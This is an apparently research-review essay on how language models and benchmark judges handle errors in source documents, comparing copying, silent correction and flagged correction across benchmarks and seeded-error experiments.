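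Developers can also use either measure as a training reward. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists reinforcement learning as one way to improve factuality. One method it cites rewards summarisers according to whether the summary follows from the source (textual entailment).

When a source contains an error that the model recognises, a reward for faithfulness gives the model credit for copying the error and none for correcting it, so training pushes $f$ up. A reward for truth does the opposite and pushes $c$ up. It also scores a true addition as highly as a supported claim, so the model has no reason to stick to the source even when the source is right. Neither reward has much effect on $f$ or $c$ if the training documents contain few errors, since $e$ then limits how often the model has to choose between copying and correcting.

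Mixing rewards for faithfulness and truth favors either always copying known errors or always correcting them, rather than a sensible compromise. Suppose a faithful claim earns $w$ and a true claim earns $1-w$, so that a claim which is both earns 1. Copying a known error then earns $w$, while silently correcting it earns $1-w$. Correcting is therefore better when $w$ is below one half, and copying is better when $w$ is above it. At exactly one half, the two are tied if the model is certain that the source is wrong and certain of the right answer, but any doubt about either gives copying the higher expected reward.

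Flagged corrections score better under this mixture if the scorer grades each claim and averages the scores. Suppose a response says "The document gives Berlin as the capital" and then "The capital is Paris." The first claim is faithful and true, so it earns 1. The second is true but unfaithful, so it earns $1-w$, where $w$ is the weight on faithfulness. The average is $1-w/2$, which beats a silent correction whenever $w$ is above zero and beats copying the error whenever $w$ is below two thirds.

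Suppose instead that the scorer grades the whole response and marks it unfaithful if any claim is unsupported. The flagged correction then scores only $1-w$, the same as a silent one, so telling the reader that the source is wrong doesn't raise the model's score.

### Assigning blame in a retrieval system

In a retrieval system, a search component finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them, so a team that finds a false claim must work out which part to repair. The documents accounted for 95 of model A's 125 false claims and 30 of model B's 80.

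A team that sees only model A's 12.5% false-claim rate might switch to model B, which lowers the rate to 8.0%. Keeping model A and correcting the documents would have lowered it further, to about 3%. With the same corrected documents, model B's rate would be about 5%, so the team would have replaced the model that makes fewer errors of its own.

A team that tracks only faithfulness will miss the problem if it uses model A, because the 3.2% unfaithfulness rate does not include the 95 false claims that users receive from the documents. If it uses model B, it will see an unfaithfulness rate of 11.5% and probably blame the model. If it then trains model B to copy every source error that it used to correct, unfaithfulness will fall to 5.0%, but false claims will rise from 8.0% to 14.5%. Silent corrections also hide source errors from the people who maintain the documents, so the errors remain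 for the next model to copy.

Correct answers don't show that the retrieval worked. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, points out that ordinary geographic tests cannot distinguish a model that uses the map data in its prompt from one that ignores the data and happens to be right. Perez's benchmark therefore labels each claim by whether it comes from the supplied data or from training, and separately by whether it is correct. Scoring only correctness would credit the retrieval system for facts that the model learned in training.

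### How current benchmarks grade a false source

Three widely used benchmarks all measure faithfulness when the source is false, although their terminology often suggests otherwise.

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind and other Google teams run, has 1,719 prompts. Each combines a document from the web with a request and an instruction to use only that document. Judge models then grade the response. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven grading templates and, for each judge, chose the one whose grades best matched human ratings. Under the template chosen for two of the three original judges, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, without using world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". The third judge checks whether each sentence is "accurate", which its template defines as agreement with the document. One failing sentence makes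 the whole response "inaccurate".

If the document says the capital of France is Berlin, a response that repeats this counts as "accurate", and one that says Paris does not. Jacovi and colleagues intend this: they write that the model must not bring in external knowledge "even if conflicting with the context document", and they distinguish factuality relative to a document from factuality relative to the world. But they call the metric a "factuality score", so a reader who sees only the leaderboard could easily mistake it for a measure of truth. The exception for trivial knowledge also makes it somewhat unclear how the most obvious source errors are scored, since the capital of France is itself trivial knowledge.

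The treatment of flagged corrections is less clear. The first template doesn't require support for disclaimers, so a response could probably add that the document may contain an error. But if it also named the right capital, that sentence would contradict the document and probably cause the whole response to fail.

Marking a whole response as failed because of one bad sentence also magnifies the difference between faithfulness and truth. Suppose models A and B write responses of ten claims each, and errors in different claims are independent. About 72% of model A's responses would be entirely faithful, compared with 29% of model B's, but only 26% of model A's would be entirely true, compared with 43% of model B's. Real source errors tend to cluster in particular documents, so the actual effect would be smaller.

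*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses the same prompts and rule with newer judges. It averages the grounding score with scores on three other tests: recalling facts from memory, searching the web, and answering questions about images. The memory test has a safeguard against source errors. Its answers had to appear in Wikipedia, but annotators also checked them against the wider web and corrected or discarded those that reliable sources contradicted. For the grounding documents, Jacovi and colleagues list quality checks on readability and the type of task, but not on whether the documents are true.

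The combined score can hide opposite changes in its parts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory test (76.4 to 63.2) but lower on grounding (69.0 to 74.2), and it had the higher average (68.8 to 62.1). Perhaps a model that knows more also adds more true facts or corrects more of what it reads. We can't tell from these scores, because the grounding judges fail an unsupported claim whether or not it is true.

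Vectara's leaderboard has a similar limitation. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, using only the passage and no internal knowledge. HHEM then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries below that line, not the share of claims. An open version of HHEM scores the Berlin–Paris pair at 0.011, so the silent correction fails decisively. (The leaderboard itself uses a newer commercial version.)

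The models are told to write a "concise and factual summary" without using anything outside the passage, which is harder when the passage is wrong. If "factual" is taken to mean "true", a model can comply only by leaving the error out. A model can also avoid the error by declining to summarise, although the prompt permits this only when the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles answered.

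Some of Vectara's researchers have used labels that separate true additions from other unsupported content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries of articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. Annotators marked unsupported content as "benign" if world knowledge backed it up and "unwanted" if it was contradictory or simply unsupported. By the majority labels, 396 summaries were unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 consistent with the article. The failure rate is 53% if only unwanted summaries count as failures and 64% if benign ones count too.

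The original FaithBench evaluation grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, which brings it closer to measuring falsehood. Tamber and colleagues left benign summaries out of their main comparison of detectors because they considered them too ambiguous. A silent correction would be ambiguous in another way. It fits both definitions because world knowledge supports it but the article contradicts it.

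*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the three benchmarks that includes false sources on purpose. It tests models with contexts that lack the answer, contexts that contradict themselves, and "counterfactual" contexts that contradict common sense or world knowledge. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes the benchmark, the expected responses are "unknown" for a missing answer, "conflict" for an inconsistent context, and the false answer for a counterfactual one. In the counterfactual task, every answer depends on a source error, so $e$ is 100% and the accuracy score is an estimate of $f$. Silent corrections and new errors both count as wrong, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

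FaithEval rewards a model for reporting that two documents conflict, but not for reporting that a document conflicts with the facts. Bang and colleagues say that a program marks a response correct if it includes the expected answer, so a response that gave the document's answer and then disputed it could still pass.

Applied to the example of the French capital, the three sets of rules give these results:

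| | Unit scored | Repeats "Berlin" | Gives "Paris" | Reports "Berlin" and corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Whole response | Pass | Fail | Probably fail |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Whole summary | Pass | Fail | Depends on the HHEM score |
| FaithEval, counterfactual task | Answer | Pass | Fail | Pass if the program finds "Berlin" |

*RECALL* also gives models passages with counterfactual information, but it is meant to test whether they can tell reliable information from unreliable. A model that always followed its context would get a perfect score on FaithEval's counterfactual task without showing any of that ability.

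## What do models do with a mistake in their source, and what should they do?

A false-claim rate misstates a model's faithfulness by an amount that depends on $f$, the share of source errors the model copies, and $c$, the share it silently corrects. Researchers can estimate both with *seeded errors*, false statements they deliberately add to a source so that they know the truth. Recent experiments of this kind give very different figures. Some of the differences shrink when the figures use the same denominator, and others come from the task, the facts and the instructions.

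### Altered names in Wikipedia texts

Li and colleagues replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones. For "soft" swaps, they added random noise to the vector that the language model BERT uses to represent a name, then chose the vocabulary word closest to the result. This might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". For "hard" swaps, they asked GPT-4o for a different name of the same type. Eight models then summarised or rephrased the altered texts, and a program searched each output for the false name and the original.

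After soft swaps, GPT-4o silently restored the original name in 5.35% of cases. The rate was 11.81% for names in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter.

These rates make silent correction look rarer than it is because the denominator includes the cases in which neither name appears (83.34% of the total). Summaries leave out most names, and a model can't correct a name it doesn't mention. The paper's appendix gives the figures needed to recompute the rate among summaries that contain at least one of the two names.

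| Position of the altered name | Summaries with either name | Original restored, share of all cases | Original restored, share of summaries with either name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 16.7% | 5.35% | 32.1% |
| First quarter | 29.1% | 11.81% | 40.6% |
| Middle half | 7.5% | 2.35% | 31.5% |
| Last quarter | 4.7% | 0.97% | 20.6% |

GPT-4o restored the true name in about a third of the summaries that used either name, copied the false one in 64%, and included both in the remaining 4%. Counting only these summaries also shrinks the effect of position from a factor of twelve to a factor of two, because much of the original gap arose from summaries drawing on the beginning of a text.

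Even the factor of two may be due more to repetition than to position. When Li and colleagues excluded hard swaps of names that occur more than once, the difference largely disappeared. Among summaries that included either the original name or its replacement, GPT-4o restored the original for 7.4% of swaps near the start, 8.5% in the middle and 6.8% near the end. A name that recurs is often the subject of the article, and may be easier for the model to recognise.

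Overall, models corrected hard swaps less often than soft swaps, in 9.7% of summaries with either name compared with 32.1%. One possible reason is that the soft method replaces even a long name with a single word, which may fit the sentence badly and make the mistake more obvious.

The string search can't measure how often models introduce new errors, because "neither name" covers both summaries that left the passage out and those that used a third name, also wrong. It also can't show whether a model recalled the original name or worked it out from clues elsewhere in the text.

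Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more, and the recomputed figures support this for Meta's Llama 3 models, where the share corrected rises from 5.8% to 13.4% to 20.1% as the models grow from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also say that reasoning models are more resistant to the problem, but their own summarisation results contradict this. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest correction rate of the eight models, at 7.65% of all cases and 41% of summaries with either name.

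The question-answering results are harder to interpret. Given a choice between the original name and a hard swap, GPT-4o chose the altered name 67% of the time overall, but 57%, 6% and 2% of the time for names near the start, middle and end. All three figures are below 67%, so the overall figure and the breakdown can't describe the same set of questions.

### Records that contradict the facts

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, from September 2026, found a much smaller effect. The researchers converted questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into short records of the form "subject, relation, object". They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real entities of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented ones. Nine open-weight models then turned each set of records into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian,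 a minority language of eastern Germany.

A judge model, Kimi K3, scored the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5. Across 32,832 matched outputs, the average was 4.49 for true records, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Counterfactual records scored 0.049 points lower than true ones. With a second judge model, the gap was 0.177 points. Under the scoring guide, a single wrong value lowers the score by one point, so 0.049 points is equivalent to about one extra wrong value in every 20 outputs. By comparison, writing in Upper Sorbian instead of English lowered scores by 1.4 points.

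The prompt left little room for correction, because it told models to use only the records and to preserve every number and date. The facts were also obscure, so models often couldn't recognise the errors they would have needed to correct. When asked to classify the records as true, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the small models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

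Whether a model classified a record as counterfactual or true made no consistent difference to how faithful it was to that record. Large models scored 4.92 for faithfulness on records they had classified as counterfactual and 4.94 on those they had classified as true. Medium-sized models were more faithful to the records they had classified as counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72), while small models were less faithful to them (3.44 against 3.88).

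Models still corrected some errors. Llama 4 Scout restored the date of the Battle of White Mountain. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

### Passages that contradict a model's own answer

Both of these experiments leave it unclear whether a model would have answered any particular item correctly without the source. To address this, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first asked each model, in several different wordings, whether an answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. They then wrote tasks around three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that implausibly contradicted it. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a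 boulder from an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party.

When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with it. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open-weight model, fell from 87.4% to 70.2% with plausible contradictions and to 41.6% with implausible ones.

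The same conflicts did little harm when the task was to copy the relevant sentence. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 for overlap with the correct sentences when the passages agreed, 79.5 when they contained plausible contradictions and 81.2 when the contradictions were implausible.

When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed, 33.7% if it contained a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. It therefore relied too much on the passage in this task, although it had relied too much on memory when it was supposed to use the passage.

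Two details limit what these results show about source errors. The plausible contradictions come from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so those passages contradict the model but aren't necessarily wrong. Only the implausible passages are clearly false. The pattern is also less stable than Sun and colleagues suggest. In a separate check on the wording of instructions, Mistral-7B did better on passage-only questions when the passage contradicted the model (about 58%) than when the passage agreed with it (about 45%), the reverse of the main result for that model.

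### False passages that replace a right answer

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a false source changes an answer that a model would otherwise get right. Its 959 multiple-choice questions ask about facts that depend on a time, a place or a particular entity, such as the minimum wage in California on January 1, 2015. Each question has a true passage and a false one, which gives a value that is correct for something else, such as the wage for a different year. The options include the right answer, the planted wrong one and "insufficient information".

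Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. Given the false passage alone, the models switched to the planted answer in 75.4% of cases and kept the right one in about 18%. Adding the true passage reduced the switches to 21.0%. With both passages, the rate was 38.1% when the false one came first and 3.9% when the true one did. Wang and colleagues point out that the passages followed the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it, and the design can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being near the question.

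Each question also had a third passage, which stated the same wrong value but correctly attached it to the other year, place or entity. Given only this passage, models chose the planted answer in 29.3% of cases. A model that uses a true statement about 2016 to answer a question about 2015 has misreported its source, while a model that copies the false passage has inherited an error from it. A faithfulness score based only on the final answer would not distinguish the two errors, because both lead to the same option.

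### False premises in a request

Chen and colleagues put the mistake in the user's request. They wrote 300 requests with false premises, such as one for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity. (Einstein won the prize for explaining the photoelectric effect.) When the requests appeared alone, eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises. They then added ordinary details to the same requests, saying that the user was writing a thesis, wanted about 50 words in a particular format, and didn't need extra explanations.

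When false premises that a model had corrected in isolation were placed in surrounding text, the model went along with between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of them. Four of the eight models exceeded 80%. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the surrounding text for each premise and counted a failure if the model went along with the premise in any version. In a separate test with one response per premise, GPT-5.1 stated the falsehood as fact in 30% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4%.

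The same test added the details one at a time. On average across six models, information about the user raised the suppression rate by 0.4 percentage points, a length limit by 8.9, and an instruction to leave out extra material by 10.1. All the details together raised it by 32.6 points. So in some of the cases that Chen and colleagues call suppression, the model is following a user's instruction to leave out commentary.

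They argue that the models have the knowledge to identify the premise as false but don't use it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words had almost the same internal representation and about the same surprisal in both conditions. This is consistent with their explanation, but high surprisal doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a word as false. The model also corrects the same premise when it stands alone, which is better evidence that it has the knowledge.

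### Why the results differ

| | Task | Mistake | Relevant instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Summarise a text | False name | None | GPT-4o restores the original in 10–32% of summaries with either name |
| *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* | Turn records into sentences | Random swap in an obscure fact | Use only the records | Faithfulness falls by 0.049 points on a five-point scale |
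| Sun and colleagues | Choose an answer | Implausible claim | Use only the passage | GPT-5.2 scores about 31 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Choose an answer | Value from another year, place or entity | None | Models switch to the false answer in 75% of cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Carry out a request | False premise in the request | Often, no extra comments | Models go along with 19–90% at least once |

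The results for Wikipedia summaries and multiple-choice questions conflict less than they seem to, because the headline figure for summaries is a correction rate and the one for multiple-choice questions is a copying rate. GPT-4o copied the false name in 64% of summaries after soft swaps and 86% after hard swaps. The 75% copying rate in the multiple-choice experiment lies between the two, although the models and tasks differ.

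Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they kept the questions the same and changed only what the model had to do with them. The closer a task is to copying, the less a model's stored knowledge interferes. The recomputed figures from Li and colleagues are consistent with this. Among outputs that contained either the original name or its replacement, all eight models restored the original less often when rephrasing than when summarising. For GPT-4o and soft swaps, the share fell from 32% when summarising to 20% when rephrasing. The published rate instead rises from 5.35% to 10.47%, because a rephrased text keeps more of the names. The tiny effect in the experiment with records may also be partly due to the task, since turning a record into a sentence is close to copying.

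Models are also more likely to resist a falsehood when they know the fact well. Wang and colleagues checked 200 questions with the options in three different orders. Only 62% of the answers that had been right without a passage stayed right in all three orders, so some of the original correct answers were probably guesses. The false passage changed 55% of the answers that stayed right in every order, compared with 71% when one correct answer was enough.

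The effect of plausibility is less clear. GPT-5.2 was much better at ignoring an implausible passage than a plausible one. In the passage-only task, an implausible contradiction hurt Qwen2.5-14B more than a plausible one, but hurt Mistral-7B less. Many of the counterfactual records were absurd (one gave the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic the name "main railway station building in Prague"), but the models mostly reproduced them accurately. Perhaps obvious nonsense makes it clear that the task is only to rewrite the input.

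None of the experiments isolates the effect of using a newer model. The models that reproduced the false records so well are mostly from 2026, but they also had the strictest prompt. GPT-5.2 is newer than Qwen2.5-14B and still lost 31 points. Models of similar age can differ widely, as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-Plus did on false premises. Wang and colleagues' 75% applies to small open-weight models that answered without reasoning first. They used GPT-6 Astra to help word some of their passages but didn't test it.

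Instructions help only partly. When Li and colleagues told models to use only the given text and not their "interior knowledge", GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made about half as many silent corrections. In the experiment with records, where the basic prompt was already strict, a further instruction to treat every record as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points. With an instruction to check facts, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 20.5% of the false premises it had previously accepted, but the same instruction had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

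Instructions can also have side effects. Wang and colleagues told models to answer only from applicable passages and to abstain if those passages were missing or in conflict. When the true and false passages appeared together, abstentions rose from 1.7% to 44.5%, as intended. But accuracy with the true passage alone fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, so the instruction made models reject some good sources too.

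### Models rarely report the conflict

A model that notices a source error can tell the reader about it, but the experiments contain few examples of this. Of the GPT-4o summaries that contained either name, about 4% contained both, so at most about 4% flagged a correction. When a judge scored summaries with both names after soft swaps, it found signs of confusion between the names about as strong as signs of correction.

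In one task, Sun and colleagues told models to combine their own knowledge with a passage that might be unreliable, and to list every correct answer. If the passage contradicted the model's own answer, the right response was to give both answers. None of the five open-weight models gave exactly those two answers more than 2.1% of the time when the contradiction was plausible. When it was implausible, the best model did so 14.3% of the time.

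Giving models both sides didn't solve the problem. In another task, models received two conflicting passages and had to report both answers. When the contradiction was plausible, GPT-5.2 averaged 59.7 on F1, a measure that combines completeness and precision. A model that always gave just one of the two answers would score 67.

Many tests can't detect when a model corrects a mistake in its source and says so. Wang and colleagues required a single letter as the answer, so a model could choose the false answer, the true one or abstain, but couldn't report that the passage seemed wrong. A model that often copies the false answer in such a test might still point out the mistake if it had room to comment.

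### Is correction the failure or the remedy?

Li and colleagues treat a silent correction as an error, while Chen and colleagues call it a "weak correction" and count it as a success.

Li and colleagues argue that lawyers, doctors and scientists often need to know exactly what a document contains, including its mistakes. Chen and colleagues focus on users who bring mistaken beliefs to a task. A student who asks for a paragraph about a speech that Einstein never gave will probably use it in an essay, and a model should prevent this if it can.

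Each argument fits its own examples better than it fits the test. The summarisation prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment is just "Summarize the given text", with no hint of who will read the summary or why. Someone who wants to learn about a topic from an encyclopedia article would probably prefer the true name. In the false-premise experiment, some users explicitly ask for no disclaimers, and a model that adds one disobeys them. Neither prompt contains enough information to determine what the user would want.

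A flagged correction largely avoids the dispute. Chen and colleagues count an explicit statement that the premise is false as a "strong correction". In Li and colleagues' scheme, an output with both names is neither faithful nor a harmful factuality error. A model that flags its corrections could therefore do well on the first benchmark without doing badly on the second.

It also protects the reader when the model is wrong about the error. Suppose that a model and its source disagree, that exactly one of them is right, and that the model is right with probability $q$. A reader who wants the truth suffers a loss $L$ from a false claim. The expected loss is $qL$ if the model copies the source and $(1-q)L$ if it silently substitutes its own version. If it reports the conflict, the reader spends an effort $k$ on checking and, let us assume, finds the right answer. Reporting the conflict is then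 best whenever

$$k < L\,\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If the model is right nine times out of ten, flagging a suspected mistake is worthwhile when the burden of checking is less than a tenth of the harm from a false claim. Silent correction is best only when the model is very likely to be right and the burden of checking is large relative to the harm. If the reader wants to know what the source contains, silent correction is wrong however likely the model is to be right.

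In practice $q$ is hard to estimate, and it is often lowest for the newest sources. People give models documents partly because the documents contain information from after the models' training. Chen and colleagues include requests about versions of AI products that did not exist, and Qwen3.5-9B accepted a larger share of these premises (68%) than of any other kind. But a model can't easily distinguish an invented version from one released after its training ended. A model that learned to correct all such references would also introduce errors into accurate news.

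### Reproducing, correcting or flagging

The case for reproducing errors is strongest when the output stands in for the source. A translation of a witness statement should keep a wrong date, because the error may be evidence about the witness. Transcripts and quotations should also keep errors, as should text generated from database records, because another program may depend on the values. The model can flag a suspected error in a separate note, so that readers don't mistake the comment for part of the document.

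Summaries serve more varied needs. A peer reviewer needs to see the author's mistakes and benefits from a note that points them out. An executive who asks for a summary of a market report mainly wants to learn about the market. Attributing the claim to its source, as in "the report puts sales at 5 million", suits both readers, and the model can add a second sentence if the figure looks wrong.

When a question is about the world, repeating an error without comment is hard to defend, especially if someone could get hurt. One of the implausible passages in Sun and colleagues' data advises people with toothache to polish away the decay with sandpaper and put motor oil on the tooth. A model that had to answer from this passage repeated the advice in full. Its answer was faithful, but a useful assistant would warn the user and say that the advice came from the document.

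Correcting a mistake without flagging it makes most sense when the user asks for an accurate text and doesn't care what the draft said, as when an editor asks a model to correct a list of dates. Even then, a list of the changes lets the editor catch any that are wrong. But many of the users in Chen and colleagues' experiment want text they can paste straight into a paper, so a warning inside the text could end up in print. A note before or after the text would avoid this, but may break an instruction to output only the text.

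### What OpenAI's guidelines say

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a guide to how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec covers conflicting instructions and default behaviour on honesty and factuality. Several of its principles apply to mistakes in a source, but they favour different responses.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists that version's headings. "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" seems to support correcting the mistake, while "Avoid overstepping" seems to support leaving a user's document alone. "Highlight possible misalignments" and "Express uncertainty" come closest to supporting flagging the mistake, if a misalignment includes a gap between what users ask for and what they are trying to achieve. The headings alone don't determine which principle should take priority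 when a supplied document is wrong.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which a model understands the task but carries it out badly. The passage doesn't distinguish a dosage the model invented from one it copied from the user's document. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. If a leaflet has the wrong dose, the last remedy favours correcting it and flagging the change, because a user who sees only the leaflet's figure or only the corrected one has no reason to check it.

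## Can a judge score faithfulness to a document it believes is wrong?

A judge model's own knowledge can interfere when it scores faithfulness. Suppose a document gives Berlin as the capital of France and a summary repeats this. The judge should compare the two texts and pass the summary. If it instead checks the summary against what it learned in training, it will reject the faithful summary and may pass one that silently changes "Berlin" to "Paris".

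### How stored knowledge distorts the score

Let $g$ be the probability that the judge flags a faithful copy of a source error, and $h$ the probability that it passes a silent correction. Assume that it makes no other mistakes. As before, $e$ is the share of claims that rest on source errors, of which the model copies a share $f$ and silently corrects a share $c$. The judge then wrongly flags a share $egf$ of all claims and wrongly passes a share $ehc$, so measured unfaithfulness differs from the true rate by

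$$e(g f-h c)$$

If $g$ and $h$ are both 1, this becomes $e(f-c)$, which is the bias from counting false claims instead of unfaithful ones when the model makes no true additions. A judge that relied entirely on accurate stored knowledge would therefore measure falsehood, even if it was instructed to score faithfulness.

Judges may also pass true additions. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias" in models deciding whether a conclusion follows from a premise. They are more likely to accept a conclusion memorized as true from their training data, whatever the premise. If a judge passes a share $k$ of true additions, measured unfaithfulness falls by a further $(1-e)ka$, where $a$ is the share of claims about sound material that are true additions.

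According to *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), this bias does harm only when the model doesn't recognise the premise as true. If the premise is true, the conclusions that follow from it are usually the true ones, so a model that checks truth instead of logic mostly gives the right answer. This helps explain why tests with accurate sources rarely expose the problem, except when the text being judged adds true claims that aren't in the source.

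### What happens when the reference answer is false

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judge models on question answering. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The questions came from four datasets: about 1,000 each from Natural Questions, SciQ (science) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that may change over time).

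The researchers replaced the reference answers with false ones in two ways. A "random swap" used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, for example, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only the plausible answers that all thirteen judges had rejected as false.

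GPT-4o then wrote sentence-length answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Each judge graded both answers against both references. The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference, so a judge should mark a false answer correct when it matches the false reference.

Random swaps lowered accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

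| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. (The paper's more detailed breakdown implies about 97% for GPT-4o with true references, but this discrepancy is small compared with the drop.) Plausible swaps had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on SciQ by 22.0 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 points for GPT-5.

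### Rejecting copies and passing corrections

A judge that ignored the false references and graded perfectly from memory would score 0%, because it would reject every answer that matched the false reference and accept every true one. GPT-4o's accuracy of 49.8% therefore does not show that it graded this way.

With random swaps on the science questions, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the false answers that matched the false reference, according to the appendix to Lee and colleagues' paper. It also correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which didn't match the reference. GPT-4o mostly passed an answer only if it was both true and in agreement with the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false.

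Other judges made the opposite mistake. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model that reasons before answering, accepted 92.7% of the false answers that matched the reference but rejected only 24.0% of the true ones. The version without reasoning accepted 18.3% and rejected 91.2%. The two failed on different answers, but their overall accuracies with false references were similar, at 58.3% and 54.7%.

These figures give rough values for $g$ and $h$. The table below applies them to the earlier hypothetical models A, which copies most source errors, and B, which silently corrects most of them.

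| Judge (random swaps, SciQ) | $g$: rejects a faithful copy | $h$: passes a correction | Model A's measured unfaithfulness | Model B's measured unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 7.3% | 76.0% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

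With Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge, the two models appear equally faithful, although model B makes more than three times as many unfaithful claims as model A. GPT-4o ranks the models correctly but overstates model A's rate of unfaithful claims more than threefold, and Qwen-3-4B-think misses about two fifths of model B's unfaithful claims. Error rates from quiz questions may not carry over to summaries, so the table illustrates how large the distortion could be but doesn't predict it for any real evaluation.

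Random swaps probably also exaggerate $g$. Mistakes in real documents are more often a wrong year or a similar name than something absurd like Joyce John II. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's $g$ on the science questions fell from 86.0% to 39.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 69.7% to 5.9%. Llama-3.3-70B still passed 36.5% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. Part of this is ordinary leniency, because it also passed 16% of plausible false answers when the reference was true. Even so, a judge like this would mainly miss silent corrections, so its faithfulness scores would favour the models that make them most often.

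### Is stored knowledge the cause?

Judges could fail on swapped references just because the questions and references no longer make sense together. To test this, Lee and colleagues collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On Natural Questions, the judges were almost as accurate with these swapped references as with the originals. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges follow a reference reliably when it agrees with their knowledge.

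The control supports this less clearly than it seems. The *original* references in this test contradicted the judges' own answers, yet the judges graded well with those too. If disagreement alone made a judge ignore a reference, accuracy should have been lower with the originals. The judges probably know little about the questions they get wrong, so they accept either reference. Some disagreements are also slight, such as "separationism" versus "secularism" for the separation of church and state.

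Other results fit the idea that strong knowledge is what matters. False references reduced accuracy more when they named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when they named an obscure one. They also reduced it more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

The judges' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded a random swap correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly when told to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o appealed to outside knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer gave Bing Russell. GPT-4o called the reference incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the answer wrong. The researchers chose only cases where reasoning had made the verdict worse,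 so the sample doesn't show how often GPT-4o appeals to outside knowledge when grading.

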